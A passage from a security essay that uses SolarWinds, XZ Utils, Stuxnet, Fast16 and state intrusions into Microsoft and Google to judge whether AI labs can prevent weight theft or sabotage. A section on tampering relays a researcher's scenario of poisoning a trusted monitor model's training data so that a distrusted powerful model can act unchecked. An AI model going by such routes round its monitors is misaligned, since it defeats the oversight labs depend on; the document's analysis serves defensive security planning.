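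The SVR copied email, documents and source code, which at an AI lab would include many algorithmic secrets, so the theft is more relevant to those than to some of a lab's other secrets. Attackers who could read a lab's messages and code for nine months would probably learn most of its unpublished methods. SolarWinds is stronger evidence of this risk than Pegasus, because one infected update can expose a whole organisation's files without the attacker having to choose the right person's phone.

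None of the investigators describes an attempt to steal a file as large and closely guarded as model weights can be, so the case does not show whether the SVR could have copied one. The firewall evidence is still encouraging, because servers that store weights have even less reason than Orion did to connect to unknown internet addresses. A lab can block those connections and also set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave. An attacker who got in through an infected package would still have to defeat both defenses. However, researchers and customers need to use the models, so the servers that run them cannot be completely cut off.

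An infected supplier could also let an attacker sabotage a model instead of stealing it. The SVR's tool changed Orion during the build without leaving a trace in the stored source code, and a similar attack on a lab could alter the data or code used to train a model. Limits on outgoing traffic would not stop this, because the attacker would not need to take anything out.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor caught early

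XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project's overstretched maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working too slowly. Jia Tan gradually took on more responsibility, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely.

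Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed that SSH logins were using more processing power than they should and taking about half a second longer. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, roughly five weeks after the infected release. By then the release had reached mainly test and fast-moving versions of Linux, not the stable versions that most companies run on their servers.

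As with SolarWinds, reading the project's stored source code would not have been enough to find the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised part of it as test files and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release. But once Freund became suspicious, he could take the package apart without the supplier's cooperation, while Orion's customers had to rely much more on SolarWinds. Open software gives outsiders a better chance of catching an attack like this, though in this case it also took a mistake by the attacker and an unusually curious engineer to notice it. A backdoor that caused no delay might have reached the stable versions, and there could be others that nobody has noticed.

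Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many researchers suspect a state because of the patience and care involved, but a small group without government backing could also have maintained a few online identities for two and a half years. XZ Utils therefore can't count as a known state operation. If no state was behind it, the case would be worse for labs in one respect, because it would mean that attackers well below the top tier can come close to planting a backdoor in software that almost everyone uses. A lab whose servers accept remote logins only from its own managed machines would have had some protection even if Freund hadn't noticed the backdoor, because the attacker would first have needed another way to reach the servers.

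## Stuxnet: reaching a network cut off from the internet

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had an air gap, meaning that nothing connected them to the internet, so the attackers built all the instructions the worm needed into the worm itself. The Orion backdoor, by contrast, needed instructions from outside, so a firewall could neutralise it. Journalists and researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

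### What the worm did

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors turn about a thousand times a second. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that broke often. Small Siemens industrial computers called controllers operated the valves and set the rotor speeds. Stuxnet changed the programs on these controllers.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found two very different attacks in the code. An early version, submitted to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, closed the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges, so that rising pressure strained the rotors. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room while the attack ran.

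The version that became famous in 2010 attacked the rotor speeds instead. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it monitored the machines for about 13 days, then commanded a speed of 1,410 turns per second for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up to their normal speed of 1,064, then kept alternating the two attacks. An IR-1 rotor flies apart at roughly 1,400 to 1,430 turns per second (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*), though 15 minutes may have been too short to reach that speed. Slowing down is also risky, because a slowing rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

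During the speed attack, the later version of the worm suspended the controller's normal program. That program also updated the speed readings, so any screen showing them would have stayed at the last normal value. This was cruder than replaying recorded readings, which many accounts say the worm did during this attack. Langner calls that claim the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He thought that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

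### How it crossed the air gap

The early version could not spread by itself, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or bring in a USB stick with an infected file for the Siemens software. The later version copied itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected in June and July 2009 and again in the spring of 2010. Langner thinks the attackers chose contractors because they had weaker security than Natanz and legitimate reasons to go there. Sooner or later, a contractor would connect an infected laptop or USB stick to the plant's equipment.

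The later version used four zero-days in Windows, two to spread and two to gain more control over a computer. It also carried certificates stolen from two hardware companies, which made parts of it look like legitimate software. Others knew about at least two of the Windows flaws well before Microsoft fixed them in 2010. According to Symantec's timeline, other malware was exploiting one in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009. The worm needed no zero-days on the Siemens controllers, because it could do what the attackers wanted using the products' ordinary features.

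A little-known Belarusian antivirus company came across Stuxnet in June 2010. By late September it had reached about 100,000 computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Contractors had probably carried it to their other clients.

Somebody may have deliberately carried the early version of the worm into Natanz. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises an investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, in which four intelligence sources confirmed that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had helped. According to the investigation, the AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer who entered Natanz several times as a technician. He collected details of the computer systems, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the worm, and he brought the worm in on a USB stick around September 2007.

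In January 2024 de Volkskrant published a different account. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that the newspaper named the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman working in Dubai, and that neither he nor the AIVD knew exactly what the operation involved. Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* adds that Costin Raiu, formerly head of research at Kaspersky, thought van Sabben might have installed the early version. The claim that a water pump delivered Stuxnet is doubtful. SecurityWeek quotes Langner's objection that a pump cannot carry a copy of it.

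The two accounts differ on who the insider was, and both rely on anonymous sources. But in both, a person with legitimate access took the worm inside in 2007, which fits Langner's finding that the early version could not have got there by itself.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

The best evidence of damage comes from the reports of international nuclear inspectors. Albright and colleagues inferred from them that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Up to 10 percent of centrifuges broke in a normal year, which would be almost 870 for a plant that size, so the plant apparently lost more in a few months than it normally would in a year.

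Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Faulty parts could also have caused the failures, and they could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor controller that the worm looked for. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years. He thought the attackers had kept the damage small so it would look like poor engineering. Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every working machine at once would have exposed the operation without causing a longer delay.

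### Did it cost a billion dollars?

The often-repeated claim that Stuxnet cost about a billion dollars is third-hand. It became prominent through the 2024 Volkskrant investigation. According to SecurityWeek, Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that development had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. The security researchers Raiu and Mikko Hypponen expressed doubts about the figure, and Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it.

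Symantec guessed that writing and testing the worm took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. Even at $500,000 per developer per year, that comes to at most $2.5 million. The rest of the operation probably cost more. Langner argued that the attackers must have tested the worm on a working copy of Natanz's equipment with real uranium gas, because the centrifuges behave differently when empty. They also had to gather intelligence on a secret plant and get people or devices into it. This work could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody has published a breakdown. Stuxnet was probably closer to an OC5 operation than the use of Pegasus was, but the billion-dollar figure is too poorly sourced to settle whether it was one.

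### How writers on AI have used the case

Aschenbrenner's list of what states can do includes "Infiltrate an airgapped atomic weapons program", which almost certainly refers to Stuxnet. Yet *Situational Awareness* also recommends fully airgapped data centres for training and running models. The two are compatible because an air gap still removes the easiest ways in, but anyone who recommends air gaps can't also use Stuxnet to argue that isolation is useless.

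In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav, of the security company Pattern Labs, and Nevo compared AI labs unfavourably with Natanz. Lahav described the centrifuges as being "at the belly of a mountain". (Natanz's main halls are underground, but the Iranian plant inside a mountain is Fordow.) He noted that the leading AI developers include startups whose products are connected to the internet and open to the whole world. If a state can get into an isolated nuclear plant, it should find a lab easier to enter.

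The comparison is fair for how attackers get in, but Natanz was less well defended than its air gap suggests. Lendvay (2016), in *Shadows of Stuxnet*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, blamed insiders' access, the worm's spread inside the isolated network, and security rules that Iran had not set or not followed. Langner noted that nobody at the plant challenged contractors who connected their own devices to its most critical systems. A lab could ban outside laptops and USB sticks from its most sensitive rooms, but it would still have to bring in data, software updates and replacement chips. Nevo mentioned in the same talk that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that takes over a computer and gives the attacker a wireless link to it, even across an air gap. Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, concluded that nuclear plants should not expect air gaps to withstand determined attackers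 and should also prepare for attacks that succeed.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that labs can protect model weights. He accepts that the United States and Israel sabotaged Natanz despite Iran's serious precautions, and repeats the billion-dollar figure as an example of attackers' enormous resources. But he argues that most attacks exploit flawed software or deceive people, that few involve getting a USB stick into a deep vault, and that a lab could make its weights more like the contents of a vault. Stuxnet is an awkward example for him because somebody did get a USB stick into something like a vault, although the attackers did not have to bring the contents out, as someone stealing weights would.

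### Why sabotage differs from theft

The attackers sabotaged Natanz by getting Stuxnet, a file of about half a megabyte, into the plant. Stealing an AI lab's weights would also require getting a much larger file out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or four million times as much as Stuxnet.

| What the attacker needs | Sabotaging Natanz | Stealing a lab's weights |
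|---|---|---|
| A way in for code or a person | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed knowledge of the target | Yes, down to individual valves and motors | Yes, mainly where the weights are and who can read them |
| A way to control the attack from outside | No | Usually, unless an insider does the copying |
| A way to bring terabytes out | No | Yes |

The worm contacted the attackers' servers from infected computers that had an internet connection, but the computers used to program the centrifuges probably had none. Langner concluded that the attackers could not have called off the sabotage once it was under way. The lack of contact hardly mattered to them, but a thief who cannot communicate with the computer holding a file cannot retrieve it.

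Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that isolating a network does not reliably keep attackers out, but weak evidence that they could remove model weights from it. An insider who could copy the weights might be able to carry them out in a pocket, since portable drives now hold several terabytes. The insider at Natanz reportedly had a much easier task, and no account of the case shows whether he could have copied a large, guarded file.

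Smaller secrets did leave Natanz. According to Langner, the attackers knew its valves, sensors and motors in great detail. If the Dutch reporting is right, the insider collected some of this information on his visits. An air gap would give a lab's algorithmic secrets similarly limited protection.

### Tampering with a model

An AI safety researcher argued in 2025 that sabotaging a lab might be much easier than stealing from it. A lab can restrict what leaves its isolated network, because the useful results of most experiments are small. Training requires so much incoming data that the lab can't restrict it nearly as tightly, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it. For example, a lab that distrusts its most powerful model might have a weaker, trusted model check its work. An attacker who corrupted the checker's training data could let the powerful model do the damage itself. If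 the powerful model is well behaved, the lab will probably watch it less closely, and the attacker would only have to undo the good behaviour in one copy.

The researcher expected states to be less interested in sabotage than in theft, since a stolen model is useful to the thief, while a model made dangerous by sabotage might harm everybody. But the attackers at Natanz evidently thought it worth years of work to delay a rival's programme, even though they gained nothing else. A government that feared losing a race to build advanced AI might make the same choice.

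Stuxnet supports the claim that a saboteur could get in, but it also shows how hard precise sabotage can be. The valve attack depended on so many details that Langner thought a change in the plant's configuration could have made it useless, and Iran did later make such changes. AI labs likewise change their code and training data all the time. But a saboteur of AI could practise without a secret uranium plant, because anyone with enough money can rent similar chips and experiment on models whose weights are public.

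A closer precedent came to light in 2026, when researchers analysed Fast16, malware several years older than Stuxnet. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. The malware spread across networks and quietly altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics software. SecurityWeek dates its use to 2005, and Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*, reports that it was probably meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme. The security company SentinelOne, quoted by Paganini in *Fast16*, saw it as a forerunner of attacks on extremely expensive computing work of national importance.

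Training a frontier model fits that description, but Fast16's method might not work well on it. Engineers may act on a false simulation result without checking it, whereas a lab tests a model after training and would probably notice if errors had made it much worse. A hidden instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances would be harder to find, but neither Fast16 nor Stuxnet shows that a state can plant one.

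### Does the difficulty protect a lab?

Outside AI safety, some scholars have drawn a much more reassuring lesson from Stuxnet. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) argued that such weapons slightly increase the power strong states already have over weak ones, rather than giving weak states an advantage. Lindsay reasoned that building them is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. Natanz fits this view well. The attackers needed several years, inside information and probably a working copy of the plant, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

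Aschenbrenner would reply that the effort required does not deter a state for which the target is a top priority. He expects intelligence agencies to "pay any cost" once they recognise the importance of AGI. Stuxnet supports him on motivation, since its makers persisted for years and built a second version when the first was not enough. But determination doesn't guarantee success. A lab can make each extra thing the attackers need, such as an insider or an accurate copy of the target, harder to obtain.

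For an AI lab, the small delay to Iran's programme is less reassuring about theft than about sabotage. Iran could replace broken centrifuges from stock, and a lab that discovered sabotage might be able to restore an earlier copy of its model. After a single successful theft, however, a lab cannot take back the copied weights.

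## Intrusions into Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google resemble an AI lab much more closely than a uranium plant does. Both write software, run data centres and employ large security teams, and Google trains frontier models itself. Chinese and Russian hackers have carried out several separate operations against Microsoft and its customers, which writers on AI often treat as one. In two of these operations, the hackers attacked customers without entering Microsoft's own systems.

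| Operation | Date | Attacker | Way in | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | 2009 | Hackers in China | A zero-day in a web browser | Google's intellectual property |
| Exchange Server (Hafnium) | Early 2021 | Hackers working for Chinese state security | Zero-days in email servers that customers ran | Customers' email |
| Exchange Online (Storm-0558) | May and June 2023 | A group linked to the Chinese government | A stolen signing key | Email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations |
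| Midnight Blizzard | November 2023 to early 2024 | Russia's SVR | A guessed password | Microsoft executives' email, then source code |
| SharePoint | July 2025 | Chinese state groups and others | Zero-days in document servers that customers ran | Customers' files and keys |

### The Exchange Server attacks of 2021

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for four zero-days in Exchange Server, which organisations use to run email on their own machines (Microsoft, 2021). A group that Microsoft called Hafnium was already exploiting them. One of the flaws let an outsider send requests as if they came from the server itself. Once inside, the attackers installed a web shell (a small program that takes commands over the web) and exported mailboxes. Hafnium's usual targets included law firms, universities, defence contractors and researchers on infectious diseases. The flaws did not affect Exchange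 Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

Within three days of the fix, other groups were attacking servers whose owners had not installed it. Victim counts vary widely. The Government of Canada's *Statement on China’s cyber campaigns* (2021) estimated that 400,000 servers were affected. Many of these were probably vulnerable but not breached, since TechTarget's *US government formally names China in Exchange Server hack* puts vulnerable servers in the hundreds of thousands and compromised networks in the tens of thousands. The White House's *The United States Joined by Allies and Partners Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) also gives a figure in the tens of thousands, and blames hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

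Some of those hackers may have been contractors. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest in Italy of Xu Zewei, whom it accuses of taking part. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a private company in China while officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed his hacking. He and others allegedly searched a law firm's mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". An FBI official said Hafnium had compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. When Xu appeared in a Houston court in April 2026, he had not yet been tried.

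The Hafnium attack shows that a state can find unknown flaws in popular software and use them against thousands of organisations before a fix exists. The attackers did not need to break into Microsoft, so the attack is not evidence about how well Microsoft protects its own secrets. An organisation could have avoided the attack by letting Microsoft host its email, but two years later a different Chinese group broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted.

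### A stolen key to Microsoft's cloud

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts, so strong passwords and login codes don't keep the thief out.

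The most detailed public account of such an attack is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. In May and June 2023 the group Storm-0558, which several sources link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time of Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing.

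The key should no longer have worked by then, because Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced the keys of Microsoft's consumer service by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after this work led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had started listing the valid consumer and business keys in one place, but it had not properly updated the code that applications used to tell them apart. Its business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Board concluded that Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account.

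The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 June. The next day, an alert that the department's security team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen logins or hacked users' devices, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens. Meanwhile, British investigators who followed Microsoft's early advice spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be unrelated to the attack.

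### What the Review Board concluded

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It based these conclusions partly on interviews with the other large American cloud companies. They had drawn lessons from earlier attacks on login systems, including Operation Aurora, and at least one of them already used each of the controls the Board recommended.

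| Control | At Microsoft | At other cloud companies | Likely effect on the 2023 intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each token against a record of tokens issued | Accepted tokens it had never issued | Google does this as far as possible | The forged tokens would have failed |
| Replace keys often and automatically | Stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | Google does this where possible | The 2016 key would have expired |
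| Limit what each key can open | One key covered all consumers and, by mistake, businesses | Amazon and Oracle give each customer separate keys | One stolen key would have opened far fewer accounts |
| Put company-specific data in tokens | No alert for tokens made by outsiders | Some companies do this | Microsoft might have noticed the forgeries itself |

These controls have limits. A company cannot check tokens against its own records when an outside service relies on its login system, and attackers may learn to copy the company-specific data. But the intrusion relied on several weaknesses at once, so fixing even one could have stopped it or made it much smaller.

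Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer capable of breaking its encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable, which was that a signing system had crashed in 2021 and saved the key in a copy of its memory, and that staff had then moved the copy to a less protected network where the attackers could reach it. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a copy containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

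Microsoft still suspected a connection with an earlier break-in. In 2020 it had bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company, and it believes Storm-0558 had already hacked the laptop of one of that company's engineers. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the attackers used this access between April and August 2021 to look for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. They clearly wanted this kind of secret, but no log or file connects the 2021 break-in with the key.

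The findings weaken the argument that AI labs cannot protect themselves. Microsoft had the resources to defend one of its most valuable secrets well but defended it weakly, even though its competitors had already shown that better defences were practical.

The findings also partly support the pessimists. Microsoft sells security products and had strong reasons to protect its signing keys, yet it left this weakness in place for years after similar attacks on other companies. A young AI lab could easily make comparable mistakes. And because nobody knows how the attackers stole the key, the finding that the intrusion was preventable applies mainly to what they did with it. The theft may have required only ordinary skill, or methods that no company could have stopped. The comparison with Google and Amazon is also limited, because the Board does not describe Storm-0558 trying the same attack on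 either of them in 2023. Their controls appeared better but had not necessarily faced the same test.

Microsoft itself believed that the attackers had limited their targets to reduce the risk of discovery, so the small number of victims is not evidence that its defences worked either.

### A guessed password on an old test account

The SVR, which had copied some of Microsoft's source code during the SolarWinds operation, attacked Microsoft again in late November 2023. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and its *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group got in. The attackers tried likely passwords on a small number of accounts, a few attempts at a time, through internet addresses that ordinary people also used. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second login step. From there, the attackers took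 control of an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to give their own applications permission to read employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the attackers had entered a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The attackers had first looked for information about themselves. Microsoft said it had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported in a second statement that the attackers had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The statement did not mention AI systems. Microsoft also said that some kinds of attack, such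 as password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold between January and February.

The stolen emails included correspondence with US government agencies, some of it containing passwords or other login details. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* called this a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to review what the SVR had taken and replace any exposed logins.

An amateur could have carried out the first step of this operation, and Microsoft said that its current rules would have required a second login step on the account. The later steps show more skill and a lot of persistence. In a few months the SVR went from a forgotten test account to executives' email, and from there to source code. For an AI lab, the lesson is more about keeping track of old accounts and not sending passwords by email than about exotic techniques. The case also suggests caution about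 a lab's first reassuring statement after a breach, since Microsoft's January statement may have been accurate when it was made but was out of date within two months.

### Microsoft's reforms and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, shortly before the SVR returned. In May 2024, after the Board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of any conflicting priority, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. That September Microsoft reported that it had removed 5.75 million inactive cloud environments, which reduced the places where an old test account could go unnoticed. It had also moved the keys that sign login tokens into specialised hardware and automated their replacement.

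These measures address the weaknesses behind the 2023 intrusions quite directly, but almost all the evidence that they work comes from Microsoft. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Rob Joyce (2024), a member of the Board and former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), praised the company's "significant effort" to replace outdated technology, but he was writing only days after the report came out. The Board could have checked on later progress, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

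In July 2025 attackers exploited zero-days in SharePoint Server, which organisations use to store and share documents on their own machines. A researcher had demonstrated related flaws at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft issued a fix on 8 July, but it was incomplete and attackers bypassed it. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to a third group based in China that also spread ransomware. The security firm Eye Security counted roughly 400 compromised systems. Victims reportedly included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The attackers also copied cryptographic keys from the servers, so they could return after the fix was installed unless the owner also replaced the keys.

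The SharePoint attacks show that Microsoft's older products still contain serious flaws, and that installing every update promptly is not always enough. A lab can avoid much of this danger by keeping servers that run such products off the internet. As with Hafnium, the flaws were in software that customers ran and did not affect Microsoft's cloud version, so the attacks don't show whether the company's reforms have made its cloud safer.

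### Google and Operation Aurora

Google is the main example of a technology company that rebuilt its defences after a state attack. In mid-December 2009 it discovered intruders in its corporate network, part of a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attack originated in China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. It thought a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. As far as it could tell, the attackers had reached only two accounts and had seen subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the contents of emails.

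Later reports made the intrusion look more serious. The New York Times reported in 2010 that the attackers had stolen software from the system that controlled users' logins to Google's services. In 2013 The Washington Post reported that they had also accessed a database of accounts that American courts had ordered Google to monitor. China could have used it to learn which of its agents the United States had identified.

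Google later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group behind Aurora looks for the source code of login systems, the engineers who write it, and the places where a company keeps its keys. Storm-0558 used such a key against Microsoft 14 years after Aurora, and Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the Aurora group.

Google responded by rebuilding its login system and its internal network. It began recording the tokens it issued and replacing keys automatically, as the Board later recommended to others. It also began requiring employees to log in with physical security keys, small devices that do not work on fake websites. For internal access it adopted its own version of an approach called zero trust, which it named BeyondCorp. Under zero trust, being on the company's network is not enough to gain access to anything. Whenever an employee opens an internal application,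 the system checks who the employee is and whether Google manages the device and considers it safe, so an intruder who takes over one office computer can no longer move freely to the rest.

### Is there evidence that Google's rebuild worked?

The clearest evidence is Google's record against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a login. In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. The figure comes from Google, but it is specific and covers one of the most common ways attackers get into a company. There has also been no public report since Aurora of a foreign state hacking into Google and stealing its most valuable secrets.

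The absence of such reports is much weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Board, Aurora compromised more than two dozen companies, and only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Since late 2023, American rules have required publicly traded companies to disclose cyberattacks that would matter to investors. A quiet theft of research might not meet that test, and no company can disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

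The absence of a reported theft is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some state has stolen important secrets from Google since 2010, and an 80 percent chance that such a theft would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should then raise one's confidence that none took place from 50 percent to about 56 percent. The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar whenever most successful thefts stay hidden.

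In 2013 The Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and were collecting data in bulk. Google did not know about the tapping, and it sped up its work on encrypting those links. In 2012, it would therefore have been wrong to conclude from three years without a reported breach that Google was secure against states.

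In 2025 criminals also obtained business contact details from a Google database held by an outside supplier, Salesforce, through a campaign of deceptive phone calls. Both that theft and the tapping bypassed the login controls that Google had rebuilt after Aurora. The rebuild probably closed the route that the Aurora attackers used and made Google a considerably harder target, but it does not show that Google could withstand a top-tier state prepared to try every other route.

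### How writers on AI have used these cases

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that AI labs cannot hold out against China's full effort without government help. To support this, he writes that Microsoft is "regularly hacked by state actors" and mentions that Russian hackers stole the emails of Microsoft executives, along with government emails that Microsoft hosts. This seems to merge two operations. Russia's SVR took the executives' emails, but Storm-0558, a group linked to China, carried out the best-known theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud.

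Aschenbrenner's description of Microsoft is fair, since Chinese and Russian groups both got into its systems within a few years, but these cases don't support his conclusion that government involvement is needed. Microsoft could have replaced an old key, deleted a test account or required a second login step without the government's help. The government helped mostly after the attackers were inside. In 2021 a court authorised the Justice Department to remove Hafnium's web shells from hundreds of computers. In 2023 investigators used legal powers to get a copy of a server that Storm-0558 had rented. The State Department detected that intrusion as a Microsoft customer, using a log that any organisation could have bought. Aschenbrenner has other reasons for wanting government involvement, such as vetting staff, and Microsoft's failures neither support nor undermine them.

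He is more optimistic elsewhere in the same essay, where he thinks private firms could probably resist "more normal" economic espionage, and that labs would be in a much better position if they protected their secrets as well as Google protects customer data. He also suggests that Google DeepMind may have the best security of any lab because it uses Google's infrastructure. But he points out that DeepMind's own safety framework, at the time he wrote, placed its protection of model weights at level 0, the lowest on its scale, which suggests that rebuilding a company's login system does not automatically secure its model weights.

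The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, also argues that AI companies cannot protect their most valuable models alone. It cites Chinese breaches of Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. The first two are probably the same event, because Storm-0558 reached the State Department's email through Microsoft. Its proposals are more modest than Aschenbrenner's government project. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about planned attacks, and federal agencies would publish security guidance. Both measures would help even a lab that could mostly defend itself.

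### AI labs on the same clouds

The Microsoft cases are relevant to AI labs because labs rent computers from the same few companies. OpenAI trained its early models on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's. Labs also use commercial services for email, documents and chat. Their security therefore depends partly on systems they can't inspect or repair. For example, no Exchange Online customer could have replaced Microsoft's old signing key.

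Big cloud companies can afford better security than most startups, so renting servers from them probably makes an ordinary attack on a lab harder. But one failure at the provider could expose several labs at once, so a state might find it worthwhile to spend much more on breaking into a cloud company than into any single lab.

The attackers' access would depend on how the lab had set up its systems. Storm-0558 used its forged tokens to read email, and Microsoft found no sign that the group had gone further. But the Board noted that the stolen key could also have given access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's login system. As with SolarWinds, this kind of access threatens a lab's algorithmic secrets more than its model weights. A lab can also control access to the weights with a separate system that does not accept the cloud company's login tokens, so that a forged token would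 expose the lab's email but not its models.

The customer's own monitoring also matters, as the State Department showed. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide security logs at no extra charge, and Microsoft had already made the relevant logs available to more customers in 2023. But the logs are useful only if somebody studies them. State's analysts had spent three years learning what normal access to their mailboxes looked like, and even so, their alert had produced false alarms before.

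AI labs are younger than Microsoft and have far fewer employees, so they should have fewer forgotten test accounts and no login system designed more than twenty years ago. But they are growing fast, and those that buy smaller companies could repeat the mistake Microsoft made with Affirmed Networks. A state could hack a promising startup and wait for a lab to acquire it. To guard against this, a lab can give the startup's employees clean laptops instead of connecting their old ones.

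## The F-35 and personnel-file thefts: large secrets copied in bulk

The intruders at Microsoft and Google mostly took emails, source code and keys, which take up far less space than a frontier model's weights. Two of the cases in Ladish's 2024 talk are closer to weight theft because the thieves copied a lot of data. In one, hackers took files about the F-35 fighter from the companies building it. In the other, hackers took background checks on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Ladish used both cases to show that states can steal data even when a government has good reason to protect it.

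### What left the F-35 programme

*Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009) recounts an April 2009 Wall Street Journal report that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35, then a $300 billion programme. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so the reported theft was at least as large as a theft of model weights might be. According to Discover's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project*, officials believed the hackers had entered through the networks of several contractors. The hackers encrypted the data on its way out, so investigators could not tell exactly what had been taken. Computerworld pointed out that nobody had explained how terabytes of data could leave before anyone noticed.

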